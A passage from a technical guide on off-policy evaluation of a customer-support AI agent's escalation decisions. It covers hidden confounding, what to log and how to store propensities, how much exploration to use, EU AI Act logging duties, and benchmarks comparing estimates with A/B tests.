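Whether 2.3 is reassuring depends on how strongly an unrecorded factor could have influenced the agent. The kind of complaint, which is recorded, offers a comparison. The agent escalates 26% of all complaints, but 50% of complex ones and 10% of simple ones, so knowing the kind of complaint changes the odds of escalation by a factor of about 3. An unrecorded factor with that much influence could reverse the conclusion, but one with half as much could not.

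### Decisions that affect other people

If the new rule's extra escalations lengthened the staff's queue and lowered the satisfaction rate after escalation from 0.7 to 0.6, the rule's value would be 0.78. Its advantage over the current agent would disappear if that rate fell below about 0.49.

The log contains some evidence about this, because the queue was longer on some days than on others. But busy days may also differ in other ways, and the new rule might make days busier than any in the log.

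An A/B test can also miss the effect if the two groups share the same human staff, because customers in both groups then wait in the longer queue. The test shows little difference in waiting time even though the new rule caused the delay. Assigning each whole day to a single policy would capture more of the effect, provided the queue clears overnight.

Some effects last much longer, as when customers stop using a service after a bad experience. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes changes that come from outside the system from changes caused by its own past actions. The paper's method handles both, but assumes that the way conditions change stays the same over time.

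People may also change their behaviour to get a better decision. Suppose a third of the customers with simple complaints learn that complex ones go to a person, and describe their problems as complex. The rule would escalate their complaints, satisfying 80% of these customers instead of 90%, and its overall value would be 0.80. Reweighting to the new mix of descriptions would give a wrong estimate of 0.78, because it would treat the disguised complaints as truly complex.

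Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, using the example of a bank that approves loans. If the bank publishes its criteria, applicants adjust before they apply. Two people who started in different circumstances can then look identical in the log, and the bank can't tell how either would respond to other criteria. The researchers propose that the bank first record each applicant's original details, then give each rejected applicant at least two suggested changes, with the chance of approval after each.

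An applicant's choice reveals something about how much of a burden she finds it to change. Suppose her chance of approval is 0.2. Paying off one debt would raise it to 0.5, and paying off two would raise it to 0.6. Let α be the burden of paying off each debt, measured on the same scale as the chance of approval. If she pays off one, then 0.5 − α is greater than both 0.2 and 0.6 − 2α, so α is between 0.1 and 0.3. If a new policy raised her chance only to 0.25 for one debt and 0.3 for two, she would pay off neither.

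Vo and colleagues estimate how α varies between applicants and use the result to predict what each applicant would do under the new policy. The importance weight then covers the whole sequence of first decision, change and final decision:

w = P_π(first decision, new details, final decision | original details) / P_π₀(the same | original details)

A doubly robust estimator combines these weights with a model of the bank's profit. The estimator needs a correct model of applicants' responses even if the profit model is right, because both of its parts use the predicted responses. Vo and colleagues also assume that α follows a log-normal distribution and that applicants choose only among the suggested changes. They further assume that applicants act independently of one another, which rules out effects like the longer queue.

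The tests simulated applicants' responses, and some used applicants' details from a German credit dataset. The estimates approached the true value as the data grew, but stayed wrong when the researchers deliberately used the wrong distribution of α. In another test, 1,000 applicants who rejected every suggestion changed their details at random. The bias this caused faded as the total number of applicants rose, because those 1,000 became a smaller share of the data. If a fixed share of applicants behaved this way, the bias could remain.

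### What the diagnostics can miss

The two standard checks on importance weights detect only one of these failures in the support example. In the table, the analyst applies plain reweighting to 1,000 complaints without any of the repairs:

| What goes wrong | Estimate | True value | Average weight | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent never escalated complex complaints | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.6 | 540 |
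| Complex complaints rise to 70% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1 | 682 |
| Escalation gets worse for complex complaints | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1 | 682 |
| A hidden factor doubles or halves the odds | 0.82 | 0.754 to 0.853 | 1 | 682 |
| The queue gets longer | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1 | 682 |
| Customers disguise simple complaints | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1 | 682 |

Both checks use only the logged contexts and actions, so they can't detect a change in outcomes or anything that happens after the log ends.

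Coverage checks on simulated logs can expose unreliable confidence intervals, as Tamano's did for missing actions. But a simulation includes only the problems its designer thought of. If the simulated agent chooses its actions using only recorded information, the intervals can have perfect coverage in the simulation and still fail on a real log with hidden confounding.

For a tougher test, the analyst can set aside the most recent weeks, use the older records to estimate how well the policy running in those weeks should have done, and compare the estimate with the real outcomes. If complex complaints had risen to 70% in those weeks, the current agent's average would have dropped from 0.734 to 0.617, and the comparison would reveal the drop.

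But if the agent stayed the same throughout, every importance weight in this comparison is 1. The check then tests only whether conditions were stable and can't detect hidden confounding or missing actions. It can also understate how much a change in conditions affects the new rule. If escalation satisfied 50% of customers with complex complaints instead of 70%, the current agent's average would fall by 0.04, but the new rule's value would fall by 0.08 because it escalates twice as many of these customers.

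The check is more informative if the company replaced the agent during the period. The analyst can estimate the new version's value from the old version's log and compare the estimate with the new version's actual results. A close match is evidence that the method worked for that replacement, but it might not work for a later version that takes actions neither earlier version tried.

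## What must be logged, and how much randomness is needed

When a company decides what an agent's software records and how often the agent departs from its usual action, it determines much of what an analyst can later estimate. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) writes the basic record as (x, a, r, p), for the context, action, outcome and propensity. The paper describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that chose news stories and landing pages while collecting logs suitable for off-policy evaluation.

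A language-model agent needs a longer record, because its prompt, tools and sampling settings also affect what it does. A complete record for one complex complaint might look like this:

| Field | Value in this record | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision key | 48213-2 | Nobody can match the outcome to the decision |
| Time of choice | 3 March, 14:07 | The analyst can't look for changes over time |
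| Context as the agent saw it | Customer's message; complex; 14 people in the queue | The analyst can't fit a good outcome model or run the target policy on the case |
| Tool responses | Order lookup: "delivered" | Fitted Q evaluation and other multi-step estimators lack part of the state |
| Available actions | Resolve, escalate | The analyst can't check overlap or average over the target policy's options |
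| Chosen action | Escalate | Every estimator fails |
| Executed action | Escalate | Overrides go unnoticed |
| Propensity | 0.5 | Reweighting and doubly robust estimators rely on a guess |
| Versions of model, prompt and tools | Model C, prompt 12, tools 5 | The analyst can't compare one version with the next |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Temperature 1, seed 90417 | Nobody can reproduce the choice or check its propensity |
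| Outcome | Satisfied (1) | Every estimator fails |
| Delay | 31 hours, within a 72-hour limit | Quick outcomes can count for more than slow ones |

Some methods work with incomplete logs. The direct method does not need propensities, and plain reweighting needs only enough context to work out what the target policy would have done.

The available actions can differ from case to case. In Tang and colleagues' framework, a service agent may choose only actions that the user has verifiably authorised and that stay within a limit on severe risk. If a customer hasn't authorised a refund to a new card, no policy could have issued one. An analyst whose log doesn't list the available actions would mistake the absence of such refunds for missing overlap.

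Logging version numbers helps engineers distinguish a drop in satisfaction caused by a prompt update from one caused by harder complaints. The Decision Service stores an identifier for the policy behind each decision and seeds the random draw with the decision's key, so engineers can rerun any choice exactly. The draw still works as randomisation because the key is unrelated to the case. At MSN, Microsoft's news site, exact reruns helped engineers trace a poor model to a bug that had reset the range of its predictions.

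The log should include tool responses because they become part of the context for the agent's next step. Rerunning a model from that step also requires the state of the tools.

### Storing the propensity at the moment of choice

An analyst can estimate propensities afterwards from how often the agent took each action in similar cases, but hidden confounding remains if the agent used information that the log lacks. Suppose half of the customers with complex complaints are angry. The agent escalates 20% of the angry customers' complaints and 80% of the calm customers', and escalation satisfies 50% of the angry customers and 90% of the calm ones. If the log omits mood, the analyst would estimate a propensity of 0.5 for all these customers. Escalation would seem to satisfy 82% of them, when the true figure is 70%. The estimate for the rule that resolves simple complaints and escalates complex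 ones would then be 0.87, when the true value is 0.82.

With stored propensities of 0.2 and 0.8, the weights would be 5 and 1.25, and the estimate would be 0.82 even though the log still omits mood. Storing the propensity therefore removes this kind of hidden confounding.

The propensity logged with each action must be that action's own. At MSN, editors sometimes lock a story in place, overriding the system's choice. Typical logging software then records the editors' story with the propensity of the story it replaced.

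Suppose the support company sends a random 10% of complaints to a person whatever the agent decides, and the log records the executed action but the propensity of the agent's original choice. The estimate for the usual rule would fall from 0.82 to 0.79, and the estimate for escalating everything would rise from 0.76 to 0.84, so the worse policy would look better. Recording both the agent's choice and the executed action solves this. Reweighting the agent's choices then gives 0.81 for the rule, which is its correct value if the random transfers continue.

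Agarwal and colleagues measured the damage from several such errors on one day of MSN data. They inserted each error into a randomly chosen 80% of the records, trained a policy on them, and estimated its value from the same faulty records. They compared that estimate with one from the remaining 20%, which were correct. Without an inserted error, the two estimates always agreed to within 5%.

| Error | How the researchers simulated it | Factor by which the estimates differed |
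| --- | --- | --- |
| Some outcomes arrive early | Moved clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of the others | 1.3 |
| Propensity doesn't match the action | Overrode 10% of the actions | 3.0 |
| Context reveals the chosen action | Added a feature marking the choice | 8.7 |
| Context changes after the choice | Reset the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| A feature disappears | Removed user demographics | 2.4 |

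These factors come from one site on one day, so they could be quite different for other systems. The support example shows how the largest could arise. A ticket number that exists only after an escalation would reveal the action, so a policy that reads it could copy the logged action every time and match every record. With two actions, the policy's average weight would be 2 instead of 1, and its estimated value would be 1.42, on a scale with a maximum of 1. MSN had tens of articles to choose from, so the inflation there could be much larger.

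Late outcomes cause a subtler bias. Suppose half of the satisfied customers whose complaints went to a person haven't answered the survey when the analyst reads the log, and the software counts them as dissatisfied. The rule's estimate would fall to 0.68, and its advantage over the current agent would shrink from 0.086 to 0.04. The Decision Service waits a fixed time after every decision, then uses a key to match the decision to any outcome that has arrived. If none has, it fills in a default. MSN waited ten minutes for clicks. A customer survey might need days, and waiting doesn't help with customers who never answer.

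### Propensities from a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, so these probabilities may seem to be ready-made propensities. But sampling settings change them. With a temperature of T, a token whose original probability is pᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The log should record the probabilities after all sampling settings have taken effect. If the model gives "resolve" a probability of 0.8 and "escalate" 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. The correct weight for an escalation is then 17, while the original probability would give 5. Some settings also discard unlikely tokens, which makes their propensity zero.

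A company that reaches a model through a provider's interface can store token probabilities only if the interface returns them. Running the text through the model again later may give different numbers. The provider may have updated the model or changed hidden instructions, and the software may split the text into different tokens. Even with an identical model, different hardware or a different batch of requests can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. An error of 1% per token, always in the same direction, would change the probability of a 300-token reply by a factor of about 20. *Advantage Matching* attributed the drift of importance weights away from 1 to a mismatch of this general kind.

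Exact token probabilities can also give the wrong propensity if the agent reasons in writing before it acts. Suppose the agent's reasoning about a complaint favours escalation half the time, and when it does, the agent writes "escalate" with probability 0.99. Using 0.99 as the propensity would give the record a weight of about 1. But the propensity given only the complaint is about 0.5, so the weight should be about 2. Running the agent 100 times on the same complaint would estimate this propensity to within about 0.10, but would take 100 times as much compute.

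### Randomising a few choices

It is simpler for the software around the model to make the random draw. The agent recommends an action, and the software switches to the other one in, say, 5% of cases. The recommendation becomes part of the context, and the propensity of the action taken is exactly 0.95 or 0.05, regardless of how the model reached its recommendation.

Some deliberate randomness is necessary because a deterministic agent gives its own action a propensity of 1 and every other action 0. Its choices can still look varied in the log. For example, an agent that always escalates complex complaints from calm customers and never those from angry ones might escalate half of all complex complaints. If the log omits mood, the actions overlap but mood is a hidden confounder, and adding mood to the log removes the overlap.

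The same problem affects many language-model routers. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that by default picks the highest-scoring of ten models. The paper also tests a variant that sometimes picks a model at random. If it did so 10% of the time, the highest-scoring model would have a propensity of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each.

Randomising between the top models when their scores are close probably reduces performance very little. When the top two scores were within 0.02 of each other, Bao and colleagues tried always choosing the model with the better overall average. This lowered performance by only about 0.86 points on a 100-point benchmark scale.

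A deterministic log occasionally shows what the alternatives would have achieved. Microsoft's cloud service used to always wait ten minutes before giving up on an unresponsive machine, so its records also showed the result of any shorter wait. Agarwal and colleagues used these records to estimate that a better policy would cut wasted time by 19%. Once the service adopted shorter waits, its records would no longer show which machines would have recovered if given longer.

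The best choices to randomise have few options and little potential for harm, such as which model answers, which of two search tools to try first, or whether to escalate. With 5% exploration and two options, no importance weight for the choice exceeds 20, whereas the weights of whole texts can be extremely large. However, the log can then be used to evaluate only policies that differ in those choices, so it can't be used to predict how customers would react to a new model's writing.

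An early technical-support deployment of the Decision Service used a similar safeguard. Existing software first narrowed the possible answers to a reasonable set, and the service chose among those. The project counted a customer asking to speak to a person as a bad outcome. It had no results to report at the time.

The harm from exploration depends on how precise the answer has to be. Suppose the company has adopted the usual rule and wants to know how well the agent would handle complex complaints itself. Of every 10,000 complaints, 4,000 are complex. The agent satisfies 30% of these customers when it handles the complaint itself and 70% when it escalates.

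| Share of complex complaints switched | Records | Fewer satisfied customers | 95% margin on the satisfaction rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 40 | 16 | ±0.14 |
| 5% | 200 | 80 | ±0.064 |
| 10% | 400 | 160 | ±0.045 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 800 | ±0.020 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many switched complaints and so costs four times as much. In compensation, the company can reuse the same records for many policies. Agarwal and colleagues give a bound on the error that holds for K policies at once, with probability 1 − δ:

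√( C · log(K/δ) / (εN) )

Here N is the number of records, ε is the smallest propensity of any action, and C is a small constant. For δ = 0.05, evaluating a billion policies takes only about eight times as many records as evaluating one, but halving ε doubles the number needed.

### The best logging probabilities

Choosing every action equally often is rarely the most efficient way to collect a log. Douglas and colleagues worked out the best propensities for plain reweighting when outcomes are yes or no. The logging policy affects the variance in a given context only through Σₐ π(a | x)² q(x, a) / π₀(a | x). Minimising this sum, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

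π₀*(a | x) = π(a | x) √q(x, a) / Σ_b π(b | x) √q(x, b)

The best logging policy favours actions that the target policy often takes and that often succeed. In one example, a streaming service can recommend one item that users play 90% of the time and another that they play 10% of the time. If the target policy picks the popular item 10% of the time, the best logging policy picks it 25% of the time. The variance of the resulting estimate is about 24% lower than if the service ran the target policy, and users play 30% of the recommendations during logging instead of 18%.

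If the target policy always takes the same action in a given context, the formula gives the target policy itself as the one to run. This is also the safest choice when the analyst knows nothing about the outcomes.

If the analyst knows neither the outcomes nor the future target policy, equal probabilities are best because they make the smallest propensity as large as possible. In the worst case, the target policy always takes the action with the smallest propensity, p, and the variance per record can be as high as 1/p − 1. With two actions, this is 1 if both have a propensity of 0.5, and 9 if one has a propensity of 0.1.

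Companies usually know something in between. For a company with a few candidate policies in mind, Douglas and colleagues replace π(a | x) in the formula with the square root of its average squared value across the candidates. Suppose one candidate escalates all complex complaints, another resolves them all, and both are equally likely. The best logging policy then escalates 60% of complex complaints.

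That figure depends on the arbitrary choice to count satisfied customers. If the company counts dissatisfied customers instead, the same formula recommends escalating 40%. With a doubly robust estimator and an accurate outcome model, the best share depends on the variance of each action's outcome instead of its success rate. The variances are equal here, so the best share is 50%. Favoring actions with higher success rates is more reliable when successes are rare, as with clicks, because the variance is then close to the success rate. Douglas and colleagues leave doubly robust estimators for future work.

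The formula also requires knowing the outcomes that the log is meant to reveal. In practice, a company would use predictions instead, and noisy predictions can make estimates from the "optimal" log less precise than estimates from running the target policy. Douglas and colleagues recommend moving each prediction towards the average across actions, and moving it further when the predictions are noisier. If the noise is as large as the real differences between actions, predictions of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.7 and 0.5.

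In one simulation by Douglas and colleagues, there are 10,000 possible actions, and the target policy chooses equally among the ten with the highest success rates. A uniform logging policy chooses equally among all 10,000, while a personalised one chooses equally among the ten that noisy predictions rank highest. They report that 1,000 records from the personalised policy matched the accuracy of 100,000 from the uniform one.

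Much of the gap comes from the number of actions. Under uniform logging, only one record in 1,000 contains an action that the target policy might take, so a log of 100,000 records has about 100 useful ones and a log of 1,000 has about one. With two actions, half the records in a uniform log match any fixed rule.

The personalised policy also risks leaving good actions out of the log entirely. If the noisy predictions missed three of the ten best actions, the estimate would settle about 30% too low however many records the company collected. In another simulation, where the target policy chose among 200 actions, the best number of actions for the logging policy was 181 with 1,000 records and 249 with 100,000, because missing actions matter more once sampling error is small.

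### Who bears the cost

Exploration gives some people a treatment the company expects to be worse, to benefit later customers. Although MSN chose at random a third of the time, clicks on the part of the page the system controlled were more than 25% higher than with the editors' order. A poor choice on MSN lost only a click, but a customer may lose money if the agent mishandles their fraud complaint.

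Randomisation is easiest to defend when both options are acceptable and nobody knows which is better. The direction of the switch also matters. At the example's original rates, switching 5% of simple complaints from the agent to a person leaves 30 fewer customers satisfied per 10,000 complaints, while switching 5% of complex complaints from a person to the agent leaves 80 fewer.

Rare cases are harder to evaluate. If fraud makes up 1% of complaints and 5% of complaints are switched, collecting 200 switched fraud complaints takes 400,000 complaints. Raising the rate to 50% would reduce this to 40,000, but would expose a much larger share of fraud victims to the experiment.

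### Legal duties and deletion

The EU's AI Act will require logs from AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. An agent that handles ordinary complaints would probably fall outside this class. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the people who verified the results.

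These duties do not apply yet. Under the amended Act on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Providers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

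A log could meet these duties without recording any propensities or alternatives. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Technical standards may add detail, but *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither the international standard on AI logging nor its European counterpart was final. With a log that meets only the legal minimum, an analyst might be able to use the direct method if the log happens to include contexts and outcomes, but would have to guess the propensities to use any other method.

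Privacy is a reason to keep less, because a complete decision record contains the customer's message and history. Article 19 explicitly lets data protection law override the six-month minimum. But deletion can bias estimates made from the remaining records. If 30 of the 60 dissatisfied customers with escalated complex complaints had their records deleted, the self-normalised estimate for the usual rule would rise from 0.82 to 0.87.

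One compromise is to delete the text early and keep the kind of complaint, the action, the propensity and the outcome, where the law allows. Reweighting remains valid because the propensity is stored, even if the agent relied on details that were deleted. This record can be used to evaluate any rule that depends only on the kind of complaint, but not a new agent that would have to read the customer's message.

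## Tests against a known answer: benchmarks and live experiments

The only way to measure an off-policy estimate's error is to run the target policy. This takes only computing time in a simulator, so most tests of estimators have used one. A company can also run two policies side by side and use one policy's log to predict the other's average outcome, or compare an estimate with the result of a later A/B test.

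### Simulated tasks

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, which ranged from small graphs to the Atari racing game Enduro. They recorded episodes under a logging policy, applied the estimators, and ran the target policy 10,000 times to get its true value. Their error measure was the squared error divided by the square of the true value, so a score of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10%. They also counted how often each estimator came within 10% of the best one. These are the estimators they recommended:

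| Estimator | How often it was near the best |
| --- | --- |
| MAGIC, using fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% |
| Visit ratios, as in Liu and colleagues | 19.0% |
| MAGIC, using Q(λ) | 17.3% |
| Q(λ), a multi-step version of fitted Q evaluation | 15.0% |
| Self-normalised per-decision weighting | 4.7% |

Even the most successful estimator was near the top in fewer than a third of the conditions. Doubly robust methods often did worse than the direct methods they were built on, especially when outcomes were noisy, the two policies were far apart, or the analyst had to guess the propensities. They did better when the recorded state omitted important information, because the weighted correction removed some of the model's bias.

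Long episodes also mattered less than many researchers had assumed. Voloshin and colleagues measured the mismatch between two policies as the largest single-step weight raised to the power of the number of steps. Errors grew about tenfold when they increased this mismatch by lengthening the episodes, but about a hundredfold when they increased it by the same amount by making the policies differ more.

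In Enduro, with episodes of 1,000 steps, no direct method convincingly beat a plain average of the logged outcomes. Using that average as the estimate means assuming that the target policy is exactly as good as the logging policy.

In 2021, Justin Fu and co-authors released the Deep Off-Policy Evaluation benchmark, a larger set of simulated control tasks. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its two parts. In one, the logs come from a learning algorithm's training, and the target policies come from other algorithms trained on those logs. In the other, the logs combine random exploration, human demonstrations and several kinds of controller, a mix closer to the logs an organisation might have.

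The benchmark has three measures. The first is the average absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers than squared error. The second is the rank correlation between estimated and true values, which is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order and −1 if they reverse it. The third, regret@k, is the true value of the best policy minus the highest true value among the k policies with the highest estimates.

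These measures can disagree. Suppose an estimator gives the right values for always resolving (0.66) and for the current support agent (0.734), but gives 0.80 instead of 0.76 for always escalating and 0.78 instead of 0.82 for the new rule. Its average error is 0.02 and its rank correlation is 0.8, but a company that trusted it would choose always escalating over the new rule and lose 0.06. An estimator that was 0.3 too low for every policy would have a much larger average error but would still rank the new rule first.

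Rankings in simulated tasks of this kind were unreliable. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) tested standard estimators on 12 tasks, and every one had a negative rank correlation on at least one task. The paper's own method had no negative correlations, but it learns from policies whose true values are already known, and it had the best rank correlation on only five of the tasks.

Ranking is much easier when the candidates resemble the logging policy. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks for two algorithms that keep a policy close to the logged behaviour. For a third algorithm without that restriction, the correlation was quite low on the hardest tasks, which simulate walking bodies.

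The Fu benchmark doesn't measure how well reweighting works with stored propensities. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021), which reuses the benchmark's baseline results, reports that the logging policy was unknown and had to be estimated to compute the weights.

These results are fairly old, and later work has reversed one of them. Voloshin and colleagues found that learned simulators could be among the worst direct methods, particularly in complex environments where small errors accumulate. But *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reports that a learned simulator from 2024, based on energy-based transition models, is the best method on the Fu benchmark. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) tests another learned simulator, which builds long simulated episodes out of shorter pieces, on tasks that each have 768 steps and ten target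 policies. I would be wary of assuming that learned simulators will work as well for support agents, because a customer's replies are far less regular than a robot's physics.

### Two policies in one shop

With their paper *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released about 26 million records from real customers of the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN. For seven days in November 2019, the site randomly assigned each page view to one of two policies. One recommended items uniformly at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, a learning method that favours items that have done well so far but keeps trying others. An analyst can therefore estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log and compare the estimate with that policy's actual click rate.

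In the campaign covering all items, the random policy had a click rate of 0.35% and Thompson sampling had 0.50%. In the menswear campaign, the rates were 0.51% and 0.67%. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when Saito and colleagues estimated the random policy's click rate from the Thompson sampling log. They averaged over 200 resampled logs of each size.

| Estimator | All items, 10,000 records | All items, 300,000 records | Menswear, 10,000 records | Menswear, 300,000 records |
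| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reweighting | 0.190 | 0.049 | 0.368 | 0.079 |
| Self-normalised | 0.164 | 0.051 | 0.366 | 0.064 |
| Direct method | 0.080 | 0.103 | 0.304 | 0.077 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.375 | 0.061 |
| Doubly robust with shrinkage | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.373 | 0.046 |

With 10,000 menswear records, every estimator's typical error was around twice the 0.16-point difference between the two policies. That isn't surprising, because a log of this size contains only about 67 clicks. With 300,000 records, the best estimator's typical error was a little over a quarter of the difference.

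The best estimator for menswear also changed with the size of the log, from the direct method to the doubly robust estimator with shrinkage that Su and colleagues proposed. In the campaign for all items, the direct method's error was larger with 300,000 records than with 10,000, as one would expect if most of that error was bias.

The test captures customer behavior realistically but is easy in other ways. Both policies ran in the same week, so conditions had no time to change between the log and the known answer. The site's action probabilities were also known, which removes most concern about hidden confounding. With only two policies, the data can't be used to study how well an estimator ranks a long list of candidates. Jeunen adds that public benchmarks of this kind tend to have few actions and noisy reference values.

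### Choosing an estimator without the answer

A company making a real decision has to choose an estimator, and usually some settings for it, from the log alone, because it doesn't know each estimator's true error.

Saito and colleagues tested Su and colleagues' automatic procedure for choosing λ, a setting of the shrinkage estimator. A larger λ leaves the importance weights closer to their original values. The procedure chooses λ by estimating the variance and a bound on the bias for each candidate value. On the ZOZOTOWN data for all items, it chose 10,000 both for estimating Thompson sampling from the random log and for the reverse. This was the best choice in the first case, but in the second its error was about 32% higher than with a λ of 1,000. The procedure still avoided the worst settings, since a λ of 1 would have tripled the error.

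The problem is harder for agents that act over many steps. An analyst can check an ordinary prediction model on held-out data, but a Q function predicts the total future outcome under the target policy, and the log contains no such totals. An imperfect substitute is to check each step's estimate against the next step. If the estimate for one step is 0.6, the outcome of that step plus the estimate for the next should also come to 0.6, and the analyst could choose the model with the smallest squared differences.

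van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain why this can reject the right answer. For a candidate Q, the average squared difference is

E[(Q − target)²] = E[(Q − E[target | s, a])²] + E[Var(target | s, a)]

where the target is the step's outcome plus Q's own estimate for the next state. The first term on the right is the error that matters. The second depends on how much Q's estimates vary between possible next states, so a candidate can lower it by making those estimates too similar.

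Suppose that after the support agent's first message, half of the customers become cooperative and end up satisfied, while the other half become hostile and end up dissatisfied. The correct values are 0.5 at the start, 1 for a cooperative customer and 0 for a hostile one. A wrong candidate has values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. For the correct values, the squared difference between each value and the next value or final outcome is 0.25 at the first step and zero at the second, an average of 0.125. The wrong candidate averages 0.065, so it scores better.

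The method proposed by van der Laan and colleagues compares candidates in pairs instead of squaring the differences. It multiplies the first candidate's step-by-step differences by the gap between the two candidates' values, then averages the products over held-out data. The correct values score zero here because their differences average zero in every state. The wrong candidate scores 0.035 because the gap between it and the correct values is largest where it is wrong. The method takes each candidate's worst score against any rival, after a penalty that allows for the possibility that no candidate is exactly right, and selects the candidate with the lowest result.

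The simplest version of this tournament needs no importance weights, but its guarantee depends on a condition about how the logged states relate to those the target policy would reach. A second version avoids this condition by weighting states by their visit ratios, which may be hard to estimate well. In the tests, the simple version did about as well as an earlier tournament on the Fu benchmark and often better on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

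Another option is to combine the estimators instead of choosing one. The combination that Jeunen tested on the ZOZOTOWN data weights the estimators according to the variances and correlations of their errors. The weights add up to 1 but can be negative. For example, suppose two unbiased estimators have standard errors of 1 and 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best combination is 1.33 times the first minus 0.33 times the second, which has a standard error of 0.89. Subtracting some of the second estimate cancels part of the first one's error because the second one's errors tend to be larger versions of the first one's.

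The method favours inputs with low variance, which is dangerous if one of them is biased. In Jeunen's simulations, including the direct method helped when logs were small. At around a million records, the direct method's estimate had very low variance but was slightly wrong, and it pulled the combined estimate towards the wrong value. Jeunen left the direct method out of the combination for the ZOZOTOWN data.

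In *GrowthHacker* (2025), Wu, Herlihy and colleagues also had language-model agents rewrite the evaluation code. The best-performing set-ups improved the results in 45% of cases. But the agents' goal was to reduce the error relative to a known true value, and a company that had this value would not need the estimate. The system also kept the best of about seven attempts.

### Comparisons with live tests

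In the best-known early check against live traffic, Li and colleagues compared the rejection evaluator's estimates with the click rates that several learning algorithms got from real visitors to Yahoo's front page. They reported close agreement. The conditions were nearly ideal, because the log contained uniformly random choices among some 20 articles. Yahoo later released logs of about 40 million records, but Saito and colleagues point out that these records come from a single policy. Outsiders can use them to compare learning algorithms but can't repeat the comparison with live results.

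Recommender systems with many more items and less randomness are a harder test. In 2018, Alexandre Gilotte and co-authors at the advertising company Criteo compared offline estimates with the results of the company's A/B tests. They found that the usual clipped and self-normalised estimators balanced bias and variance poorly, and proposed corrected versions. A year later, Alois Gruson and co-authors at Spotify reported that offline estimates for playlist recommenders correlated well with A/B test results, and that offline evaluation was likely to identify the best candidates for live testing.

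Saito and colleagues note that the results of both studies are impossible to reproduce because the data are private. Criteo researchers Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026) write in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* that off-policy evaluation is still difficult to apply reliably in realistic settings and can't generally replace A/B tests.

Companies also decide which comparisons to publish, and that probably makes the methods look more accurate than they are. Suppose an estimator predicts the direction of a live test correctly 70% of the time, and many teams each check it on ten tests. About 15% of the teams will see nine or ten correct predictions. If only those teams publish, readers will conclude that the estimator is right at least 90% of the time.

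A second kind of selection happens before any live test starts, because companies typically use offline estimates to choose which policies to test. Some of the chosen policies have high estimates by luck, which makes a useful estimator look worse than it is. If the true improvements and the offline errors vary equally, and the company tests the 10% of candidates with the highest estimates, their average estimate will be twice their average true improvement. The correlation between estimates and true improvements will also fall from 0.71 among all candidates to about 0.38 among those tested.

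Policies that screening wrongly rejected never get a live test, so these comparisons leave out those errors. A company could measure them by sending a few randomly chosen low-scoring candidates to live tests, provided they were safe to run. A public list of planned comparisons would help with the first problem.

### When the A/B test picks the wrong policy

Checking offline estimates against a live test treats the live result as the truth, which is fair when the test is large. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) found in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that a small A/B test can pick the worse of two policies more often than offline evaluation does.

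One study used records from the video app Kuaishou in which nearly all of 1,411 users had watched nearly all of 3,327 videos, so the true value of any recommendation policy could be calculated. The study built pairs of policies of known quality and simulated 10,000 tests of each pair. For one fairly similar pair, comparing the two groups' averages picked the worse policy in 27.49% of the tests. Plain reweighting of the log from just one of the two policies, policy A, picked the worse policy in only 9.05%.

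The offline estimates of each policy's value were in fact noisier than the A/B test's averages. They still gave a better comparison, because of how the errors combine:

Var(V̂_A − V̂_B) = Var(V̂_A) + Var(V̂_B) − 2 Cov(V̂_A, V̂_B)

An A/B test uses different people for each policy, so the errors are independent and their covariance is zero. Offline evaluation uses the same records for both policies. If the log happens to contain unusually easy-going viewers, both estimates will be too high, and most of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Overestimating the worse policy while underestimating the better one can reverse their ranking. In the simulation, this led to the wrong choice in 20.26% of the A/B tests and 3.39% of the offline comparisons.

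In the support example, the errors in the estimates for the current agent and the new rule have a correlation of 0.71, so a log gives a more precise comparison than an A/B test of the same total size. With only 100 complaints, an A/B test would rank the worse policy higher about 15% of the time, compared with about 4% for reweighting the current agent's log.

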